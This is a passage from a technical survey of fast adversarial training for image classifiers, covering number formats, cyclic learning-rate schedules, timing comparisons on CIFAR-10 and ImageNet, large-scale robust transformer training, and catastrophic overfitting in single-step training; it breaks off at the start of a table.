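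Some defences exploit this fragility. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) adds random precision switching to adversarial training, and reports 9 to 14 points more robust accuracy under PGD-20 for networks trained with FGSM-RS or PGD-7. *EMPIR* (2020) found that MNIST networks with only a few bits per number scored higher under FGSM than full-precision ones. Coarse rounding and random switching can both mask gradients, so these scores may overstate robustness. The results also concern the precision at which a trained network runs, so they have little bearing on whether 16-bit training makes it less robust.

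No published experiment appears to compare adversarially trained networks that differ only in the number format used for training. Wong and colleagues write that mixed precision sped up free training without hurting performance, but they give no accuracy figures for the comparison. Pan and Yao hold training settings constant across more than twenty methods but do not vary precision.

Indirect evidence makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely. The PGD-7 network that Wong and colleagues trained in mixed precision scored almost five points higher than Mądry and colleagues' older model, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. But the networks and schedules also differed, so this comparison could not detect a loss of two points or less.

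### BF16, TF32 and FP8 on current GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs have supported BF16 since the Ampere generation of 2020. It needs no loss scaling, and Qi and colleagues describe it as the standard format for training large language models. In an adversarial attack, BF16 keeps small gradients from rounding to zero, but it represents bright pixels eight times more coarsely than FP16.

FP16 still has advantages where small differences matter. When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, one program often generates the text and another computes the gradients. Qi and colleagues found that rounding errors in BF16 made the two programs compute different probabilities for the same text, and that switching to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. It is unknown whether adversarial training would also benefit from FP16's finer spacing between values.

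Ampere GPUs also introduced TF32, which has the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. Programs keep their numbers in FP32, and the tensor cores round them to TF32 just before multiplying. PyTorch has long used TF32 by default for convolutions. A "single-precision" run on a recent GPU may therefore already use tensor cores, in which case 16-bit formats save less time than in the 2020 measurements. A robustness test in nominal FP32 may also contain unintended rounding errors unless the tester turns TF32 off.

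FP8 uses 8 bits, half as many as FP16. In its more precise version, which has three fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/16 apart, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 is about half that spacing. Multiplying the image by a constant doesn't help, because the spacing grows in proportion. A network trained on FP8 inputs would often receive the same values for a clean image and an attacked one, so at least the first layer would need a finer format.

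## Shorter training schedules and the full account of the CIFAR-10 speed-up

One-step attacks and half precision both shorten each epoch. Wong and colleagues also cut the number of epochs from about 200 to as few as ten, which saved more time than either of those changes. They did this mainly by changing how the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient in each weight update, varies during training.

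### The cyclic learning rate

A conventional schedule keeps the learning rate near 0.1 until accuracy stops rising, divides it by ten, and repeats this two or three times. Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, proposed raising and lowering the rate linearly between two bounds. A small CIFAR-10 network needed 25,000 updates to reach 81.4% clean accuracy with this schedule and 70,000 with a fixed one.

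Smith also tried a schedule in which the learning rate only fell, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after 25,000 updates. He took this as evidence that the rise matters too, but the comparison is weak. The falling schedule stopped at a rate of 0.001, while the cyclic one ended near 0.00001, and the lower final rate alone could explain the difference.

Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, shortened training to a single learning-rate cycle with a very high peak. Their 56-layer ResNet reached 92.4% on CIFAR-10 in 10,000 updates with a peak learning rate of 3, compared with 91.2% in 80,000 updates of conventional training. A wide ResNet reached 91.3% in 50 epochs with one cycle and 90.3% in 800 epochs with the conventional schedule. The gain was smaller for a DenseNet, which needed 150 epochs to match 400 conventional ones.

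A high learning rate moves the weights quickly early in training, when they are far from a good solution. Starting near zero keeps the first updates from throwing the random initial weights off course. The rate later has to fall because at a high rate the weights keep overshooting and cannot settle. A conventional schedule makes each reduction only after accuracy levels off, whereas a single cycle lowers the rate without that delay. Smith and Topin add that high rates regularise the network, making it less likely to fit the training images too closely. Other forms of regularisation then have to be weaker, so for the DenseNet they cut weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to a hundredth of its usual value.

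Wong and colleagues used one symmetrical cycle. For a run of N epochs with a peak rate λ, the rate after t epochs is

- 2λt/N in the first half of the run;
- 2λ(N − t)/N in the second half.

With N = 15 and λ = 0.2, the learning rate is 0.08 after three epochs, 0.2 halfway through the eighth, 0.08 again after twelve, and zero at the end. The whole run takes about 5,900 weight updates.

Smith chooses the bounds with a range test, which raises the learning rate steadily for a few epochs while the researcher tracks accuracy. The lower bound is the rate at which accuracy starts to improve, and the upper bound is the rate at which it becomes erratic or starts to fall. Wong and colleagues instead used the highest peak rate at which the loss did not diverge. Their peak of 0.2 for PGD-7 and FGSM-RS is only twice the conventional rate and far below Smith and Topin's 3. They also kept weight decay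 at a typical 0.0005, so their schedule is a mild version of super-convergence.

### DAWNBench

The idea of using these schedules for adversarial training came from DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University opened in November 2017. Entrants competed to train a network to a fixed accuracy in the least time, using any hardware, network and training method they chose. The targets were 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The final winner on CIFAR-10 took 10 seconds with eight V100 GPUs (Jordan, 2024, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*).

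A contest to reach a fixed accuracy fastest could reward networks that do well only on the contest's own test images. To check for this on ImageNet, the organisers collected 2,864 new photographs. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the fast entries scored 91.3% to 92.6% on them, compared with 92.2% for a standard ResNet-50. The faster training had reduced ordinary accuracy little or not at all, but nobody in the contest measured robustness.

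Many winning entries relied on tricks specific to one dataset or network. Wong and colleagues adopted only two general techniques for CIFAR-10, the cyclic learning rate and mixed precision.

### Time to 45% robust accuracy

They then looked for the shortest run with which each method reached 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Because the rate falls to zero only at the end of a run, stopping a 30-epoch run halfway does not give the result of a 15-epoch run. They therefore trained separate networks for every length, three at a time, and averaged the results. They also timed the two older public programs on the same GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti:

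| Program | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes | Passes over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, new | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 | 80 |
| Free, m = 8, new | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 | 80 |
| FGSM-RS, new | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 | 30 |
| PGD-7, original | 205 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 | 1,640 |
| Free, m = 8, original | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 | 205 |

The original PGD-7 program ran for almost three and a half days, and FGSM-RS finished in just over six minutes, 783 times faster. Newer hardware plays no part in this ratio, since every run used the same type of GPU. The ratio is the product of three factors:

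| Change | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs of PGD-7 | 205 epochs | 10 epochs | 20.5 |
| Smaller network, half precision and new code | 1,456 s per epoch | 105 s per epoch | 13.9 |
| One-step attack instead of PGD-7 | 17.49 min | 6.34 min | 2.8 |

(The rounded factors multiply to slightly more than 783.)

The one-step attack, the main subject of "Fast Is Better than Free", contributed the least of the three changes to the speed-up. It made each epoch 4.1 times faster, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs while PGD-7 needed 10, so total training time fell only by a factor of 2.8. The other two changes alone made PGD-7 training 284 times faster.

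The 20.5-fold reduction in epochs probably overstates the effect of the cyclic schedule, because the original program trained for a number of epochs fixed in advance, while the new runs used the smallest number that met the target. The older network may have passed 45% well before epoch 205. Isolating the schedule's effect would require training the same network with a conventional schedule and searching for its shortest successful run too, but Wong and colleagues report no such experiment. For free training, which needed a much lower peak learning rate, the number of epochs fell only 2.6-fold.

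### What made each epoch 13.9 times faster

The old and new programs trained different networks, as their public code shows. *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the TensorFlow program of Mądry and colleagues, bases its network on "w32-10 wide". The description mentions five residual units, which must mean five in each of three stages, since two convolutions per unit plus the first convolution and the final layer then give 32 layers. The original code for free training, *free adv train*, builds on the same program and also uses TensorFlow. Wong and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 in PyTorch.

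The wide network has about four times as many weights as the PreActResNet-18, but its convolutions need about 12 times as many multiplications because many of its filters work on large feature maps. A forward pass takes about 6.6 billion multiplications per image in the wide network's convolutions and 0.56 billion in the PreActResNet-18's. The change of network could therefore explain most of the factor of 13.9.

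Free training is a cleaner check because both versions make one full pass per batch. Its epochs became 15.1 times faster. If time were proportional to multiplications, the smaller network would account for a factor of 12, and half precision and the new code together would account for the remaining factor of about 1.3.

But running time is not strictly proportional to the number of multiplications. Small networks often leave part of a GPU idle, so switching to the smaller network may have contributed less than a 12-fold speed-up, and the other changes more than estimated. The contribution of half precision is especially hard to isolate. Coleman and colleagues profiled a half-precision ResNet-50 from DAWNBench and found that about 85% of its running time went to operations that did not use the tensor cores. PyTorch may also have run the same operations faster than TensorFlow, and the old PGD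 program moved images between processors at every attack step. Separating these effects would require timing the wide network in the new code and the small one in single precision, but the published timings include neither run.

Describing the newer code in *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, Wong, Rice and Kolter credit mixed precision and cyclic learning rates with cutting PGD training from about 3.5 days to just over an hour, but they overlook the change of network. The one-hour figure refers to a 40-epoch run that took 68.8 minutes, 72 times faster than the original. Fewer epochs account for a factor of 5.1 and faster epochs for a factor of 14.1, and the epochs are probably faster mostly because the network is smaller. Applying the two techniques to the original wide network should therefore give a much smaller speed-up.

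### What a 45% target favours

The target is close to the accuracies published for the older methods and to FGSM-RS's best result of 46.06%, but PGD-7 reached 50.69% in a longer run. The comparison therefore measures how long FGSM-RS takes to get near its best accuracy, but stops timing PGD-7 when longer training would still improve it. FGSM-RS could not have been timed to a target of 48%, because its best result was below that.

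*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how a later contest dealt with this problem. MLPerf sets its targets close to the best known result for each network, partly so that entrants cannot gain speed by lowering the final quality, and partly because a low target makes the finishing time depend more on luck. In five runs of a ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy varied much more in the first 30 epochs than later.

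When a target is close to a method's limit, chance also affects whether a run reaches it. In Coleman and colleagues' reruns of DAWNBench entries, one ImageNet entry reached the target in four runs out of five and another in only three. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, compared with 0.08 for PGD training. A single six-minute run may therefore fall short of 45% even if the average over such runs reaches it.

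The target also doesn't include clean accuracy. In the longer runs, all three methods met the robustness target, but clean accuracy was 83.81% for FGSM-RS, 82.46% for PGD-7 and 78.38% for free training. The times also exclude the many runs needed to find the peak learning rate and the number of epochs. Reusing the published settings avoids that search, but a new dataset or perturbation budget may require another.

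### Faster recipes, compilers and newer GPUs

Ordinary training has become much faster since 2020. Jordan trains a network of seven convolutions and about 2 million weights to 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 seconds on one A100. The learning rate still follows a triangle, but it peaks a fifth of the way through and then falls for the rest of the run. His baseline needed 45 epochs and 18.3 seconds. The largest improvement came from setting the first layer's filters in advance from the statistics of small image patches, which cut training to 21 epochs and 8.0 seconds. Smaller changes, including better starting weights and a rule that mirrors each image every other epoch, reduced it to 9.9 epochs and 3.83 seconds.

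The last 14% came from `torch.compile`, which translates a PyTorch program into code that uses the GPU more efficiently. Compilation takes up to several minutes, so it saves time overall only when someone trains many networks.

AI agents now tune such recipes too. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), they cut the training time of Jordan's 96% recipe from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. They shortened the run from 45 epochs to 42 and made the learning rate peak after 5% of the run instead of 10%. One earlier attempt was about as fast but averaged 95.956% accuracy, just under the 96% target.

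None of these timings is for adversarial training, and no published experiment appears to apply the full recipes to it. If time scales with the number of passes, PGD-7 training of Jordan's network for 9.9 epochs would take about half a minute on an A100 without compilation. The trained network's robustness is unknown, but there are two reasons to expect it to be poor. The network is just large enough for 94% clean accuracy, and robust classification needs more capacity. The preset filters in the first layer also rescale image patches so that patterns that vary little in natural images become as strong as those that vary a lot. An attacker's small changes may fall largely into the weaker patterns, and the first layer would then amplify them.

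Compilation should carry over more easily, because it changes the results only by small rounding differences and because an attack step uses the same operations as ordinary training. But for a single six-minute run, compiling could take more time than it saves.

Newer GPUs have shortened adversarial epochs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 10.0 seconds per epoch for one-step training on an A100. At that speed, the 15-epoch schedule would take two and a half minutes.

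More recently, researchers have mostly used the extra speed to train for longer. Pan and Yao use a one-cycle learning rate for all their methods but train for 100 epochs, because they compare final robustness instead of the time to reach a target. Their FGSM-RS training takes 1,902 seconds (about 32 minutes), five times as long as the 2020 record, and their PGD training takes 6,954 seconds (just under two hours).

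## Training robust ImageNet models

An ImageNet epoch covers about 1,250 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 epoch. Wong and colleagues still trained a robust ImageNet classifier in 12 hours on one machine in 2020, partly by starting with small images. The most robust models now come from far longer training runs, but some of those runs also start with small images.

### More classes and smaller budgets

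Robust training would be harder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 even if the images were the same size. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of 999 wrong labels, and many of these are close to the right one, since the classes include more than a hundred dog breeds.

The attacker also has 150,528 values to change in a 224-pixel colour crop, instead of 3,072. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, with the same average weight, a budget of 2/255 on an ImageNet crop shifts the output 12 times as far as 8/255 does on a CIFAR-10 image. (A unit with more inputs usually has smaller weights, so the real difference is smaller.)

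Researchers therefore use smaller budgets. Even a budget of 2/255 defeats an ordinary network. A ResNet-50 that Shafahi and colleagues trained without attacks classified 76.04% of clean images correctly, but only 0.05% under a PGD-50 attack of that size. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) call 4/255 the most common setting, and RobustBench uses it for its ImageNet ranking.

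### Free training on four GPUs

Shafahi and colleagues used free adversarial training to train ResNet-50 models with a perturbation bound of 2/255 and batches of 256 images. Each run took less than 50 hours on four P100 GPUs.

| Repeats of each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-100) |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 71.21% | 36.25% |
| m = 4 | 64.45% | 43.40% |
| m = 6 | 60.64% | 41.89% |
| m = 8 | 58.12% | 40.00% |

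On ImageNet, four repeats worked best at every perturbation budget from 2/255 to 7/255, whereas eight worked best on CIFAR-10. The shorter ImageNet schedule may explain the difference. With four repeats, the 92-epoch version that Wong and colleagues later timed makes 23 passes through the training set, close to the 25 that a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run makes with eight. Eight repeats on ImageNet would allow fewer than 12 passes.

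With perturbations of up to 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with PGD-2, which took about three and a half times as long as free training. PGD-2 reached 64.13% clean and 36.32% robust accuracy, compared with 60.21% and 31.82% for free training. A ResNet-152 nearly matched the PGD-2 results with free training, in 2.4 times the training time of the free-trained ResNet-50. On these figures, using a larger network improved robustness with somewhat less training time than using a stronger attack, but a larger network is also slower to run after training.

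### The 12-hour recipe

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FGSM-RS for 15 epochs on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They used mixed precision and a varying learning rate, as on CIFAR-10, and took two more techniques from the DAWNBench entries.

One change was to exempt batch normalisation from weight decay. After normalising its inputs, each batch normalisation layer multiplies every channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Weight decay would pull both towards zero, directly weakening the layer's output. The exemption covers only about 53,000 of the network's 25 million parameters.

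The other technique was progressive resizing, in which the images grow during training. A ResNet can work with images of different sizes because its filters slide across the image and its last layers average over all positions. Training has three phases:

1. For six epochs, use images resized to 160 pixels, in large batches.
2. For six epochs, use images resized to 352 pixels, in smaller batches.
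3. For three epochs, use the original images, in still smaller batches.

The batches shrink because larger images take up more GPU memory. The learning rate rises from 0 to 0.4 in the first epoch, then falls to 0.04 by the end of phase 1, 0.004 by the end of phase 2 and 0.0004 by the end of phase 3.

### How image size sets the time

The network processes crops of the resized images. Wong and colleagues adapted most of their ImageNet code from the free-training program, which takes 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel images. Readers can work out the crop sizes in the three phases from the published times.

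Free training took 34.0 minutes per pass over the training set in single precision. Phase 2 took 65.97 minutes per epoch, or 33.0 minutes per pass, so its crops were almost certainly 224 pixels wide, as in free training. If time is proportional to the number of pixels, phases 1 and 3 used crops about 131 and 295 pixels wide. Crop widths are usually multiples of 32 because a ResNet-50 shrinks an image 32-fold from input to final layer, and the nearest multiples are 128 and 288.

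| Phase | Resized image | Probable crop | Pixels relative to phase 1 | Minutes per epoch | Time relative to phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 128 | 1.0 | 22.65 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 352 | 224 | 3.1 | 65.97 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Original | 288 | 5.1 | 114.45 | 5.1 |

The time per epoch is therefore almost exactly proportional to the area of the crop. Fifteen epochs at a constant 288 pixels would take an estimated 28.6 hours in single precision, about twice the 14.6 hours that training with progressive resizing took. At a constant 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet training, they would take 16.5 hours, so progressive resizing saves only about 12%. Its main benefit is that the network finishes training on larger images without taking longer overall.

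FGSM-RS is 4.3 times as fast as free training, mostly because it makes fewer passes over the training set. It makes 30 passes, two in each of 15 epochs, while free training makes 92. This difference accounts for a factor of 3.1. Increasing the image size during training and using mixed precision each contribute a factor of about 1.2.

De Jorge and colleagues left out the resizing when they tried N-FGSM on ImageNet, because it requires storing two more copies of the dataset. While debugging, they happened to find that N-FGSM did better if the learning rate dropped straight to 0.04 after the first epoch and stayed there for the next five. Plain FGSM and FGSM-RS did not benefit from this change. De Jorge and colleagues left further tuning to future work because ImageNet runs required too much computation.

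### Accuracy after 12 hours

Wong and colleagues compared their recipe with free training on the same machine, testing with PGD-50 and ten restarts:

| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

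FGSM-RS and free training have nearly the same robust accuracy, but the clean accuracy of FGSM-RS is 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5.0 points lower at 4/255. Free training is also a modest baseline, since PGD-2 had beaten it by 4.5 points at 4/255.

Wong and colleagues also tried free training with their whole recipe at 4/255, using three repeats. With the equivalent of 15 ordinary epochs, robust accuracy was only 22.18%. Doubling the length, which made the computation equal to that of FGSM-RS, raised it to 27.08%, and a slightly larger attack step gave 27.81%. They warn that they did not tune the recipe for free training. The longer run made only ten trips through the training set, compared with 23 in the original version, which probably explains much of the shortfall. (They list identical clean accuracies for the short and long runs, around 50%, which looks like a copying error.)

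FGSM-RS seems to have lost clean accuracy more because of its short schedule than because of its one-step attack. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained a ResNet-50 at 2/255 with each method for a similar time, 115 hours for FGSM-RS and 108 hours for free training. FGSM-RS had higher clean accuracy (67.83% against 65.81%) and higher AutoAttack accuracy (43.58% against 40.80%).

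At 4/255, however, the ResNet-50 trained with FGSM-RS in the same experiments scored 66.75% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A smaller ResNet-18 scored 21.11% under AutoAttack. The code notes for the 12-hour recipe list long training and very small learning rates among the causes of such collapses, so a short schedule may have protected the original model. "Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size" proposes ATAS, a one-step method that adjusts the size of the attack step. With ATAS, the ResNet-50 scored 30.07% under AutoAttack after about the same training time.

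Memory limits some other one-step methods. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) gets its best CIFAR results from saved perturbations, which take too much memory on ImageNet. Its ImageNet experiments therefore use a version that starts from the previous batch's perturbation. That version was more accurate than FGSM-RS and free training on both clean and attacked images, at perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It took slightly more computation than FGSM-RS and much less time than free training.

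### Newer networks and longer runs

After 2020, researchers who wanted the most robust ImageNet models moved away from ResNet-50 and one-step attacks. Many now use vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then combines information across all the tokens. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized ViT with 16×16-pixel patches, so a 224×224-pixel image becomes 196 tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch with PGD-2.

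Others use ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The first layer of ConvNeXt and ViT models cuts the image into patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this layer with a short stack of convolutions. Their smallest ConvNeXt has 28.6 million weights, slightly more than a ResNet-50, and reached 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 20 points higher than the ResNet-50 trained with ATAS.

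In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared such models with two much larger ones of their own. The table below gives compute relative to Swin-L, a transformer in which tokens exchange information only within small windows. All accuracies are for perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Model | Attack steps | Training images processed | Compute | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
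|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | 384 million | 0.5 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional first layers | 3 | 128 million | 0.3 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L | 3 | 384 million | 1 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 2, then 3 | 5.2 billion | 7.5 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 2, then 3 | 5.2 billion | 12 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The ConvNeXt-L figure leaves out the ordinary training that produced its starting weights. By the same count, the 12-hour recipe needs roughly 1/400 of Swin-L's compute. A run of 384 million images equals 300 epochs of ImageNet, 20 times as many as Wong and colleagues used.

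### AdvXL: small images first, then stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues call their method AdvXL. It applies the idea of progressive resizing to transformers and also strengthens the attack partway through. By default, it trains in two stages:

1. Pre-train for 200 epochs on 112-pixel images with PGD-1.
2. Fine-tune for 20 epochs on 224-pixel images with PGD-3.

Halving the width and height of the images leaves a quarter of the tokens, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. If each epoch of PGD-K counts as K + 1 passes, pre-training takes as much computation as 100 full-size passes over the training set, and fine-tuning takes as much as 80. Using full-size images and PGD-3 for all 220 epochs would take 880 passes, almost five times the combined total of 180.

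With a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues varied the image size in the first stage and kept everything else the same:

| Pre-training image size | Pre-training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

Hiding three quarters of the patches in full-size images saves as much computation as resizing the images to 112 pixels. Training this way gave 49.3% robust accuracy when the visible patches formed one block and 46.5% when they were scattered at random. Resizing loses fine detail but keeps the whole object in view.

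The method does not suit every network. Swin normally groups tokens into seven-by-seven windows, but a 112-pixel image leaves only a three-by-three grid in its last stage. Wang and colleagues could not train Swin on small images without redesigning the network.

### One-step attacks at this scale

In AdvXL's first stage, a one-step attack worked as well as a two- or three-step attack. Pre-training with one, two and three steps gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% robust accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was highest with one step.

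Fine-tuning with PGD-3 raised robust accuracy by about 13 points, of which about 11 came from the full-size images and extra epochs rather than the stronger attack. The network trained on 112-pixel images had 39.3% robust accuracy without fine-tuning, 50.6% after fine-tuning with PGD-1, and 52.5% after fine-tuning with PGD-3. The two additional attack steps therefore added only 1.9 points of robust accuracy, and they lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points.

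The PGD-1 version was trained only on one-step attacks, for 220 epochs with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and did not collapse. The ResNet-50 that fell to 0.00% had the same perturbation budget, but the runs differed in too many other ways to identify why only one collapsed. They used different networks and image sizes, and AdvXL used heavy augmentation that blends pairs of training images. The 50.6% score was measured with PGD-20, and AutoAttack would probably give a lower one.

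Wang and colleagues pre-trained their largest models with two attack steps, so those results do not show whether one step would have been enough. All the earlier models in their comparison used two or three steps throughout training. With so few steps, switching to a one-step attack saves little, because going from PGD-2 to PGD-1 only reduces the passes per batch from three to two.

### A billion images

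Larger transformers need more varied data than ImageNet provides. When Wang and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, ViT-H/14 scored 54.9% under PGD-20, just 0.2 points above the smaller ViT-L/16, although it took more than three times the compute. After they added ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, and lengthened the schedule, ViT-H/14's lead grew to 2.2 points. ViT-L/16 gained 1.4 points from the more varied data even when it processed the same number of images.

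The two record models also used DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels. To train on captions, Wang and colleagues used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The encoder turns each caption into a vector and stays fixed during training. The image model learns to produce a vector that matches the image's caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the attack perturbs the image to worsen that match.

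ViT-g/14, which has about a billion weights, processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. This follows the three-phase pattern of 2020 on a much larger scale, and over 99% of the images were at the smallest size. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks from the start would have taken about 20 times the compute.

### Robust ImageNet models in 2025 and 2026

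Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack with larger models and generated images. The loss began to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting, so they changed their training strategy to reduce this. Their result is only half a point higher than Wang and colleagues' 71.0%, a difference of about 27 images on the 5,000-image test set that Wang and colleagues used, following RobustBench.

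Much research still uses models of intermediate size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, each trained for 300 epochs, and a ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule. The ConvNeXt-L scores 78.8% on clean images and 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025 were this ConvNeXt-L, the Swin-L, their smaller variants or models built on them.

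The compute needed to train a robust ImageNet model varies widely. The 12-hour recipe takes about two GPU-days on 2018 hardware, while Wang and colleagues say training at their largest scale takes thousands of GPU- or TPU-days. Starting from a pretrained model takes much less than those largest runs. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adversarial training of a pretrained CLIP model on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one A100 for ViT-B/16 and about six days on four A100s for the larger ViT-L/14. That method also needs a caption for every training image, and generating the captions took another ten days on two A100s, almost as many GPU-hours as training the larger model.

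## Why single-step training can suddenly lose its robustness

A network in single-step adversarial training can do well for a dozen epochs or more and then lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch. This collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, caused the 0.00% scores of several FGSM and FGSM-RS networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers largely agree on what happens and know several conditions that make it more likely, but they disagree about the cause.

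### What the training log shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

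Clean accuracy usually rises too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS at 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It collapsed in epoch 13:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust checkpoint | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

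A researcher who logs only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would think the run had suddenly improved. On CIFAR-100, the same method ended with 39.40% accuracy on clean images and 47.41% under FGSM, so the attack made the images easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking in 2016.

Ordinary overfitting means doing well on the training images and badly on new ones. Wong and colleagues pointed out that in a collapse, robust accuracy drops to zero even on the training images. The network has overfitted to the attack used in training. Robust overfitting is a separate, gradual problem that also occurs in runs that never collapse.

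A collapsed network can recover, though it rarely does. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained a network with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs. The network collapsed at epoch 22, was robust again from epoch 45, then collapsed after about epoch 71 and did not recover.

Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch. An attack that is too weak can miss it. In a collapse that Pan studied, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with step size 2/255 rose to 86%, while a ten-step PGD attack defeated the network.

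### What makes a collapse likelier

A larger step is the most direct cause. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports 200-epoch runs of plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 that differed only in step size. The test was PGD-50 with ten restarts at ε = 8/255:

| FGSM step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 90.71% | 33.36% |
| 4/255 | 89.67% | 35.16% |
| 5/255 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
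| 6/255 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 8/255 | 89.78% | 0.00% |

Larger steps improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy until the run collapsed, when clean accuracy jumped by almost four points. In the paper's FGSM-RS runs, the limit on step size was ε at a budget of 8/255 and ε/2 at 16/255. Both are about 8/255, so the absolute step size seems to matter more than its ratio to the budget.

Larger perturbation budgets (ε) are riskier because the step size normally grows with ε. Longer training schedules also lower the largest ε at which single-step training works. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255. In the 200-epoch runs, the limits were 5/255 and 8/255, even though FGSM-RS used a smaller step relative to ε. The learning-rate schedules also differed, so the number of epochs may not be the only reason.

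Starting from zero instead of a random point also raises the risk. FGSM-RS computes the gradient at a point shifted by random noise and keeps that noise in the final perturbation. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that removing the noise from either place made training fail.

Some images are also more likely than others to trigger this loss of robustness. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* describes FGSM-RS runs on subsets of CIFAR-10 sorted by the size of the image gradient. As the step size increased, models trained on the subsets with large gradients lost their robustness first.

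These conditions do not predict every case. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-RS run lost its robustness after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not collapse. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was reversed. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with several seeds. Free adversarial training and PGD-2 can also collapse, but at larger perturbation budgets than plain FGSM does. Which runs collapse also depends partly on chance. Pan found that adding measurements to the training program changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements altered the sequence of random numbers.

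### The loss between the image and its FGSM example

FGSM finds a strong perturbation only if the loss is close to linear over the whole step. As an example where it is not, the invented numbers below give the loss for one image at several distances along its FGSM direction, with a budget of eight levels. If only two labels are plausible, the network is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.69.

| Distance moved (levels) | Loss before collapse | Loss after collapse |
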